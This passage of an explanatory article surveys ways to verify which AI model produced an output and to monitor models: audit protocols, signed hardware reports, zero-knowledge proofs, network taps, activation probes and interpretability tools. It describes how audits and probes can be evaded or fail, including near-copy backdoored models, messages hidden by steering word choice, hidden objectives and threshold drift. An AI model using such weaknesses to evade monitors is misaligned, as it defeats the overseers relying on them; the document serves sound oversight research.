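1. The provider runs the model and gives the auditor the root of a tree built over the intermediate values, known together as the execution trace.
2. The auditor chooses random paths that lead from the output back through the layers to the input.
3. The provider opens the entries on those paths.
4. The auditor checks them against the root and tests whether they are consistent with the computation that the provider claims to have run.

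Random openings detect common errors but can easily miss rare ones, so a provider that changed one number in 131 million would be very unlikely to be caught. The protocol's security therefore depends on what Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, which means that when two models behave differently, their traces differ in so many places that a few random openings will probably reveal a swap.

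Checking a path from output to input can catch a company that ran a small model and wants to pass its patch off as the large model's work. The company cannot use the small model's trace, because almost no step in it would follow from the large model's weights. It could instead run the large model as well, use that trace for the lower layers, and invent numbers for the upper layers so that the trace ends in the small model's patch. The only wrong steps would then be at the layer where the two parts meet, and the path has to cross that layer. If most of the invented numbers there differ from the ones the large model computed, the path will probably reach a number that does not follow from those below it.

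Checking this way takes very little computation. Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger than those of full cryptographic systems. The provider must keep the trace until the auditor has chosen what to check, or be able to regenerate it bit for bit.

The auditor gives up certainty, because trace separation is a statistical regularity, which Anchuri and colleagues measured on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. It applies to models that are functionally dissimilar, so it is a much better defence against a cheaper substitute than against a near-copy. Suppose someone retrained the company's model slightly so that it misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears. On an ordinary bug report, the altered model and the original would do almost the same thing, and their traces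 might be too close to tell apart. If the auditor also accepts small discrepancies at each step to allow for rounding, a provider could try to spread a large deviation over many steps that each pass, which is another reason to want bit-exact arithmetic.

The auditor can therefore conclude that the committed model, or one similar to it, probably produced this output. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for settings where many queries together make detection likely, or where a provider faces penalties if caught. This may be enough for an audit of a whole service. In a dispute over one patch, the auditor could still be wrong, and the chance of error depends on how much the suspected substitute differs from the committed model.

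### Chips that sign for the software they load

Both methods so far ask the provider for evidence after the fact. A trusted execution environment has the hardware produce evidence at the time. It is a protected area of a processor that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Designs vary, but the sequence is broadly this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
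2. When the server starts the protected environment, the hardware hashes the software as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs a short report containing the measurement, the random number and a small field that the software inside can fill in.
5. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of software it has inspected.

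The signature covers the software that started, but not each multiplication that followed. It also does not automatically cover the weights, which the software often loads later as data. For the report to identify the model, the software must hash the weights file and put the result in the field it is allowed to fill. It can also put the hash of a reply or a probe score there.

This method disturbs ordinary operation the least of the four. The model runs on its usual arithmetic at close to its usual speed, and a signature takes a fraction of a second. The method also extends easily to readings. If the shortcut probe runs inside the protected environment, the chip can sign a record identifying the program that computed 0.91. *Towards Computational Provenance* proposes this kind of protected receipt for intermediate values.

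The auditor has to trust that the manufacturer made the chip correctly, kept its signing keys safe and certified only genuine hardware. It also has to trust that the company has not broken into the machine, even though the company keeps it in its own building and has as much time as it likes. Academic researchers have extracted signing keys from several generations of such processors, and anyone with a stolen key can sign a report about software that never ran. A business customer may accept this risk, but two rival governments checking each other's data centres probably would not, especially if the manufacturer were in one of the two countries.

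Even an uncompromised chip can show only that genuine hardware of this type started this software and that the software supplied this hash. If a bug makes the recording code read layer 21 instead of layer 20, the chip will still sign the wrong score, and the auditor can find the mistake only by reading the code.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement would be that the committed weights produced this reply from this input. The auditor could check the proof without the weights, the activations or the company's type of chip.

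An outsider can check some calculations without repeating them. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where all three are square matrices with 4,096 rows. Recomputing A × B takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the outsider can pick a random list of numbers r, compute B × r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C × r. This takes about 50 million multiplications. If each entry of r is drawn from a billion possible values and C is wrong anywhere, the two results will match at most one time in a billion.

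Proof systems for whole models extend this idea to every step of the computation and also hide the numbers. In outline, the provider writes out the computation as a huge table and encodes it with enough redundancy that a single false step spoils much of the encoding. It commits to the encoded table with a hash, then uses the hash to generate the random positions of the entries it must reveal. The provider cannot predict these positions before it has fixed the table, so no auditor has to be present to choose them. Random masking keeps the revealed entries from exposing anything about the weights.

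A full proof system also removes the weak point of Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, which relies on errors spreading through the trace by themselves. That happens only when the two models are different enough. In a full proof system the encoding spreads the errors, so someone who substitutes a near-copy with one altered weight is no less likely to be caught than someone who substitutes a completely different model.

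The obstacle has been speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that the gap has been closing over the past two years. As an example of earlier speeds, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint whose method took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. It also describes early results from the start-up Attestable, whose system runs on a single H100 graphics chip and handles up to 16,000 tokens, with its matrix multiplications rounded to integers.

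On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages with the verifier. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. Then, for each request, it produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint generated the output tokens.

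Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq report these figures for one H100 with 24 processor cores:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
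| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but only when it proves 24 requests together, and the whole batch takes almost four minutes. For a single request, it proves about 17 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about a minute. The comparison with ordinary serving is also slightly uneven because FlashProve used 4-bit weights and the ordinary system used 8-bit weights.

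At these rates, proving a million requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about three and a half months and generate nearly 19 terabytes of proofs, more than the 16 terabytes needed to record one layer of the example model for every response. Few companies would pay 70 times their normal computing bill to prove everything. But FlashProve works on requests after the model has answered them, so a company can combine it with spot checks. If the company has committed to its transcripts and an auditor picks 300 of them, one H100 can prove them all in about 47 minutes, and the auditor can verify the proofs in under an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

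The present limits are more serious than the cost. Razzaq notes that each request can have at most 1,024 tokens. A coding model that reads a bug report and the relevant source files may need many thousands. The measurements are for one open model with its public 4-bit weights. A company that serves its model in another number format would have to make sure it proves the same version it serves, because the two versions can give different replies.

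An outsider also needs to check that the software matches the theory. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in the language Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. These proofs are a strong safeguard for the protocol as written in Lean, but Pogorelec points out that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs are three different versions of the system. Anthropic does not promise that they agree, and somebody still has to compare them by hand. Everyday checking uses a fast verifier in C++, which agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof.

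The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantees. A fault in it is a greater risk to the provider than to the auditor. A sound verifier should reject a bad proof however it was produced, but a faulty prover might leave out some of the masking and leak information about the weights.

Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

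Of the four methods, a zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust. The auditor relies on the hash function, the verifier's code and the public fingerprint, but not on anyone's honesty or hardware. This gives the auditor firm grounds to conclude that the weights with this fingerprint produced these tokens, but does not show what kind of model the fingerprint belongs to. FlashProve's proof covers only the tokens, so it does not verify the probe's value of 0.91.

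Adding the score looks feasible, because a simple probe just multiplies each number in one layer's list by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. *NANOZK* describes a system that would suit this well, because it proves each layer separately. Neighbouring proofs must match on the list that passes between them, which is the list a probe reads. A provider could attach one more small proof at layer 20 to show that applying the committed probe to the committed list gave a score of 0.91.

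### Taps on the cables

All of these methods check records that the company chooses to present, so none of them can show that the company presented everything. A company could serve most of its customers honestly, prove that each of those replies came from the recorded computation, and still run something else on the same machines without logging it.

One response is to watch the cables. Cankaya notes growing interest in network taps that would make sure that only monitored communication enters and leaves an untrusted data centre. One example is a 2026 research submission by Cankaya, Kryś and others, on fingerprinting all of a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Combined with the methods above, taps could form a complete system along these lines:

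1. Taps on every cable into and out of the cluster copy all the traffic. A device at each tap computes a hash of every message, adds the time and signs both. The auditor receives the signed hashes and never sees the customers' text. If neither side trusts the other's device, each can attach its own to the same signal and compare the results.
2. The company keeps the messages and a replay log, including the batch size at each step. With each reply it also sends out a hash of the last layer's list, so that the taps record a commitment to the internal computation.
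3. Later, the auditor picks some of the signed hashes at random, say 300. For each one the company must produce the message, along with the keys to decrypt it if necessary, and the auditor confirms that it matches the hash.
4. The auditor reruns the model on the logged input, on the same type of chip or with an emulator, and compares the reply and the last layer's hash bit for bit.

The taps reveal omissions. They record a signed hash of every message, whether or not the company logs the message, and the company fails the check if it cannot produce the message behind a hash. Dai and colleagues caught missing entries in agents' records in the same way, using an independent ledger.

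Exact recomputation can detect a message that a provider has hidden in an ordinary-looking reply by steering the choice between equally plausible words. A tap records the reply without revealing the steering, but when the auditor reruns the model with the logged random seed, the steered words do not appear.

If 1% or more of the traffic had come from undeclared computation, the probability that all 300 checks would succeed is at most 5%. The system cannot detect work that stays inside the cluster and sends nothing out, or traffic on a cable that nobody tapped. It also has to be built into the data centre, so it suits an agreement between governments better than a customer with a faulty patch.

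### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the customer's auditor has a proof, which cannot be wrong, that the named model ran on this bug report, wrote this patch, and had a list at layer 20 from which the shortcut probe computed 0.91. This settles the execution claim and, because the proof includes the probe, the reading claim.

A probe with random weights would also produce a score, possibly the same 0.91, and the company could prove that score just as rigorously. The two probes differ in how their scores relate to shortcuts in other responses, but the proof covers only this response. It therefore cannot support the claim that the model represented a shortcut.

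To test the causal claim, the company could run the model again with the activation changed, and prove that run too. The auditor would then be certain of both patches, but would still have to judge whether the change had removed the shortcut and nothing else.

Proofs are even less help in showing that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. The objective would be part of the committed weights, so the proof would still verify. Proofs about other requests would not reveal it either, however many there were, and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to keep the auditor from learning anything about the weights. Proofs can, however, connect a deployed model to evidence gathered elsewhere. As Pogorelec notes, an outside evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. If the evaluator and the customer both hold proofs against the same fingerprint,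 the evaluator's tests were at least run on the same weights that wrote the patch.

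## What does a probe on a deployed model measure?

A proof can establish that the shortcut probe gave 0.91 at layer 20. Whether that score is a reason to distrust the patch depends on how the company built the probe and how often the probe gives such scores to patches with nothing wrong.

### Building a probe

The company might have built its probe like this:

1. It collects a few thousand bug reports with the model's responses. People, or another model, label each response 1 if it took a shortcut and 0 if it did not.
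2. It runs the model on each example again and saves the residual stream at one layer.
3. It fits a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the residual stream, and a constant, b. The fitting software starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them many times, so that examples labelled 1 score higher and examples labelled 0 score lower.
4. Using examples it kept out of the fitting, it picks a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of the honest responses reach. Any score at or above the threshold raises an alarm.

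The simplest design is the linear probe. For a text of n tokens, whose lists at the chosen layer are x₁ to xₙ, it computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2.3 becomes 0.91. The average over tokens gives one score for the whole text. In the example, n is 1 because 0.91 is the value for a single token.

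A linear probe reads numbers the model has already computed, so on a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide it needs only about 16,000 operations per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama-3.3-70B, a model of that width, takes about 140 billion. Live monitoring still has some overhead. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe cut the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's chips and by 0.6% when it had its own chip.

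### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens works badly when the part that matters is short. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and each ordinary token scores −1, the request on its own averages +5. If the same request appears in the middle of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the overall average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

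*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, not the reply. The task is hard because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, and both look somewhat like everyday programming.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, using activations from the layer halfway up the model. They chose thresholds on a second set of prompts and measured errors on a third, which contained several kinds of prompt that the probes had never seen:

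| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks and short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks reworded to get past safeguards | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one set. The ordinary prompts in the test are all about coding, while those used to choose the threshold are unrelated to it. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short ones with whole software repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

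The threshold minimises a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights reflect what Google can tolerate in a product, and another operator could reasonably choose different ones.

With averaging, the linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe is meant to do better by learning which tokens deserve more weight:

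$$f = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\,q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{\,q \cdot y_j}}$$

Here y is a token's list after a small neural network has shortened it, v gives the token's score and q sets its weight. Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up the results. But this is still an average, so in a long enough text the ordinary tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose the probe gives each of the 100 harmful tokens 403 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then get 98% of the total weight in a thousand-token prompt, but only 4% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

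The MultiMax design therefore drops the average. Each head takes its highest-scoring token and ignores the rest:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Adding code around the request cannot lower the maximum score but can raise it, because 900,000 tokens offer many chances for a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues finally selected a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, and then the maximum of those averages.

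| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (ten-token averages, then maximum) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

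An ordinary attention probe performs well if its training data includes long prompts, but including them made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe performs nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. The researchers chose it after seeing the test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic averages its probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one token with an extremely high score could get a whole conversation flagged. The probe also reads every layer instead of one, which lowered the share of attacks it missed.

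### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in the table, but running it on every prompt costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. A cascade runs the probe on every prompt and the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. It lets a prompt through if the score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model.

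The cascade of the selected probe and Flash made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that 8% of prompts went to Flash, and in another that about 3% did. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Google says that these findings informed the misuse probes it now runs in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The production probes may differ from those in the paper in design, thresholds or error rates. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring also includes activation classifiers, alongside automated investigators.

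### When almost every alarm is false

Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are malicious, and that a probe catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Of the 10,094 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred is right. In general, if a share π of the prompts is malicious, the share of alarms that are right is

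$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

An operator that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away about 105 innocent users for each malicious one. Now suppose a language model checks all the alarms and has the same error rates as the probe:

| | Malicious prompts | Harmless prompts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
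| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The language model reads only 1% of the traffic, and nearly half of the alarms left after its check are correct. But this assumes that it is as accurate on flagged prompts as on general traffic, which is unlikely because the harmless prompts that reach it already looked malicious. In the Gemini tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless questions about security. At 14%, about 1,400 false alarms would remain after the second check, and only 6% of the final alarms would be correct.

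A cascade therefore works best if its two stages make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers.

The second stage also cannot recover the five malicious prompts that the probe missed. An operator can reduce such misses by lowering the probe's threshold and passing on more traffic. Anthropic measured a cascade of this kind on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 passed on and 500 flagged. If 100 in a million were malicious, as in the example,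 at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. The real number of malicious exchanges is unknown.

Base rates also affect how to read a single score, such as the 0.91. Suppose the company trained its shortcut probe on equal numbers of honest and dishonest patches, and that 91% of patches scoring 0.91 in such a mixture are shortcuts, which is odds of about 10 to 1. If only one patch in 10,000 takes a shortcut in real use, the odds fall to about 10 to 9,999, so a patch with that score has about a 0.1% chance of being a shortcut, not 91%. That is still about ten times the chance before the patch was scored.

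### Whose labels?

For cyberattacks, security experts could label many of the Gemini examples, but other properties are harder to define. McKenzie and colleagues built probes for "high-stakes" conversations, in which the text suggests that the model's words or actions could lead to serious harm. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples in four languages, and read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80.

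The probes were then tested on six sets of texts that differ substantially from the training data, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and requests to use software tools. The average AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks the texts, was above 0.91. This is a strong result for probes trained only on invented examples, and medium-sized language models did about as well on the same task. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved the AUROC further.

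A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds an operator would want. McKenzie and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that the probes suit the first stage of a cascade and should not directly trigger actions on users.

GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those it found ambiguous. Real traffic contains ambiguous texts, so a deployed probe would probably do worse. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o's labels are sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes rather than a broader one.

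A probe's score measures how closely the activations at one layer of one version of a model resemble those that went with a particular label in the probe's training data. People often give the score a name that overstates what it measures, such as "malicious intent" or "deception". If a burglar and a locksmith send the same model the same words, the activations and the score are the same, even though the senders' intentions differ. A high score also doesn't show that the model used what the probe detected, which only an intervention can test.

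What a probe measures also depends on how its training data is labelled. Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe twice, once with a label for each conversation and once with a label for each request, action or explanation within it. The first probe was better at recognising that a conversation contained harm somewhere, and the second was better at finding where. Both scores could be called "cyber misuse", although they measure different things.

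### Topic and wording

If the examples labelled 1 share a topic or a style, a probe can score well by detecting that instead of the property it is meant to detect. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts do this. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well as the probes, and the probes performed poorly on unfamiliar data. In controlled experiments, the researchers traced the probes' success to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

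The high-stakes probe has the same weakness. It gave a high-stakes label to a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and the label changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". Wording such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score for serious situations.

The training data helps explain this. A classifier given only the words in each text could separate the high-stakes training examples from the low-stakes ones with 89% accuracy, even though the researchers had tried to remove the most revealing words. But a classifier based on word counts did far worse than the probe on the six outside test sets. The probe must therefore detect something more general than vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues' result does not hold for every probe.

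Topic also affects the Gemini probes. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless questions about security. The gap was even larger for Flash, a full language model that reads the text.

For the shortcut probe, the company could write pairs of bug reports that mention tests equally often, where only one report in each pair leads the model to take a shortcut. If the probe gives both reports the same high score, it is probably responding to the topic of testing.

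### Different traffic, same threshold

A probe's error rate depends on the traffic used to measure it. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then kept that threshold fixed. On similar test data, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

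The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. It flagged 5.7% of single harmless questions about security, and it caught only 78.7% of harmful requests about hacking techniques. The false positive rate was about ten times higher on the security questions than on the coding sessions, even though the weights and threshold were the same. A company that sells one model to both programmers and security firms would need to measure the rate separately for each group. Probes are also less effective against people who try to evade them than these figures suggest.

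### A new model behind an old probe

Developers often update a model and would prefer not to rebuild every probe. An old probe still produces a score from the updated model's activations, so there is no visible error. But training has changed those activations, and the probe's threshold may now be wrong.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts on public models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its original value in the other seven.

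In the worst case, the change from a base Mistral model to its instruction-following version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a million harmless prompts, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. With an update to a later Mistral model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement.

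Developers can easily miss such a change if they check only AUROC, which moved by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update adds 2 to every score, AUROC stays the same while many harmless prompts move past the threshold.

Most of the first nine comparisons involve turning a base model into an instruction-following one, which is a larger change than most product updates. The other nine are closer to routine updates. Among these, the false positive rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not fully explain why their results differ.

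Some changes are much safer for probes. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that storing a model's weights with fewer digits largely preserved the performance of existing probes, while further training often damaged it. Moving to another chip seems safer still. When Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two generations of Nvidia chip, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, so a bit-for-bit check of the record would fail. But the false positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

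Operators usually repair this by resetting the threshold, which takes little work. They keep a set of harmless prompts, score them with the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them reach it. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 prompts in the first nine comparisons, and it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the model now gets. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires labelled harmful examples.

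Researchers are also trying to make probes that transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, where it reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer in the other direction performed close to chance. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that methods which match two models' activations more closely do not necessarily transfer probes better. A probe that transfers well by AUROC still needs its threshold set again for the new model.

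To find out how unusual the score of 0.91 was, the company would have to score a set of honest patches using the version of its coding model that wrote the customer's patch, and count how many reach 0.91. If the company has updated the model since the customer received the patch, running the old probe on the new version will not show this.

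## What do tools that turn internal activity into words measure?

A probe can only detect what someone trained it to detect. If the company had never thought of building a shortcut probe, it would have no score for the customer's patch. Other tools start from the activation itself and describe its content in words, so they can turn up things that nobody was looking for. Here is what four of them might produce from the layer-20 list on the last token of the bug report:

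| Tool | Invented example of its output |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature 20,417, labelled "code written only to satisfy tests", at strength 3.1 |
| Jacobian lens | tests, fix, skip, quick, pass |
| Natural language autoencoder | "Debugging request; a quick way to silence the failing tests probably comes next" |
| Activation oracle | "Yes", when asked "Is the model planning a shortcut?" |

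These outputs are much easier to read than a score of 0.91, but also easier to mistake for facts about the model. Saying that the tool produced these words is a reading claim, while saying that the words are true of the model is a meaning claim and needs separate evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed stock. Researchers call these directions features. In the basic design, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i from the activation x, then uses the strengths to build a copy of x:

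$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1. Training sets all the e, b, d and c so as to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, an autoencoder could use 16,384 features to copy a list of 8,192 numbers exactly without explaining anything about them. It would use one feature for the positive part of each number and another for the negative part. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so training favours directions that capture a lot at once. These directions often correspond to something a person can name, but the formula doesn't require them to.

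The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a direction is present at strength a and does not overlap with others, the best value of f is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8 and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still drop the weak ones.

Training produces features as numbered directions, without names. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common, so the label describes the feature at its strongest. Feature 20,417 might reach strength 12 only on code written to cheat its tests, but strength 3 on any discussion of testing. A fairer way to check a label is to give it to someone along with new texts, including some on which the feature is weak, and measure how well they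 predict the feature's strength on each.

The remainder, x − x̂, contains whatever the features miss. Researchers often report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy that is always the average activation. At an FVE of 0.8, the error is typically about 45% (√0.2) of the activation's distance from the average. Some of this error may be noise, but some may be concepts that have no feature. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the error is significant and shows no sign of going away. They worked on these tools at Google DeepMind for much of 2024, and say they still do not know what a lower error implies about what the tools can do.

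Gaps in a tool's coverage can matter a great deal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder trained on general text to a model with a hidden motive. The autoencoder's features revealed one of the model's odd habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind it.

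Sparse autoencoders have also done badly on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues expected a classifier built on a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Attempts to use features to make models forget selected knowledge gave similarly poor results. A likely reason is that a probe can use any direction in the activation, whereas a classifier built on features can use only those the autoencoder has learned and loses any information they don't capture.

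The same team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovery. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and to extract a hidden goal. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and were still developing new versions in June 2026. These positions are compatible because a label that is wrong a third of the time can still help an investigator find something worth checking, but a company that quotes the label as a finding needs to know how often it is wrong.

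### Reading words from the middle layers

A lens skips the labelling step by using the model's own vocabulary. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the prediction head to an activation from a middle layer, although the head normally converts only the last layer's activation into scores for each token. The method works well in later layers, but activations in earlier layers may not yet be in the form that the prediction head was trained on.

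The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it as follows:

1. They run the model on a thousand ordinary prompts.
2. For each layer ℓ, they compute how a tiny change to the list at one token would change the final layer's list at that token and every later one. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change.
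3. They average these matrices over tokens and prompts to get one matrix per layer, Jℓ.
4. To read an activation h, they multiply it by Jℓ, apply the prediction head and sort the tokens by score.

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \ \ (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

W is the matrix in the prediction head, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The output is a ranked list of the words that this activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts.

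In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", and none of these words appeared in the output. In the last few layers the lens gave "edly", the next token.

The lens detects only the part of a model's representations that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passages with two different tasks. When they asked it to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model must have represented the tense both times to respond correctly.

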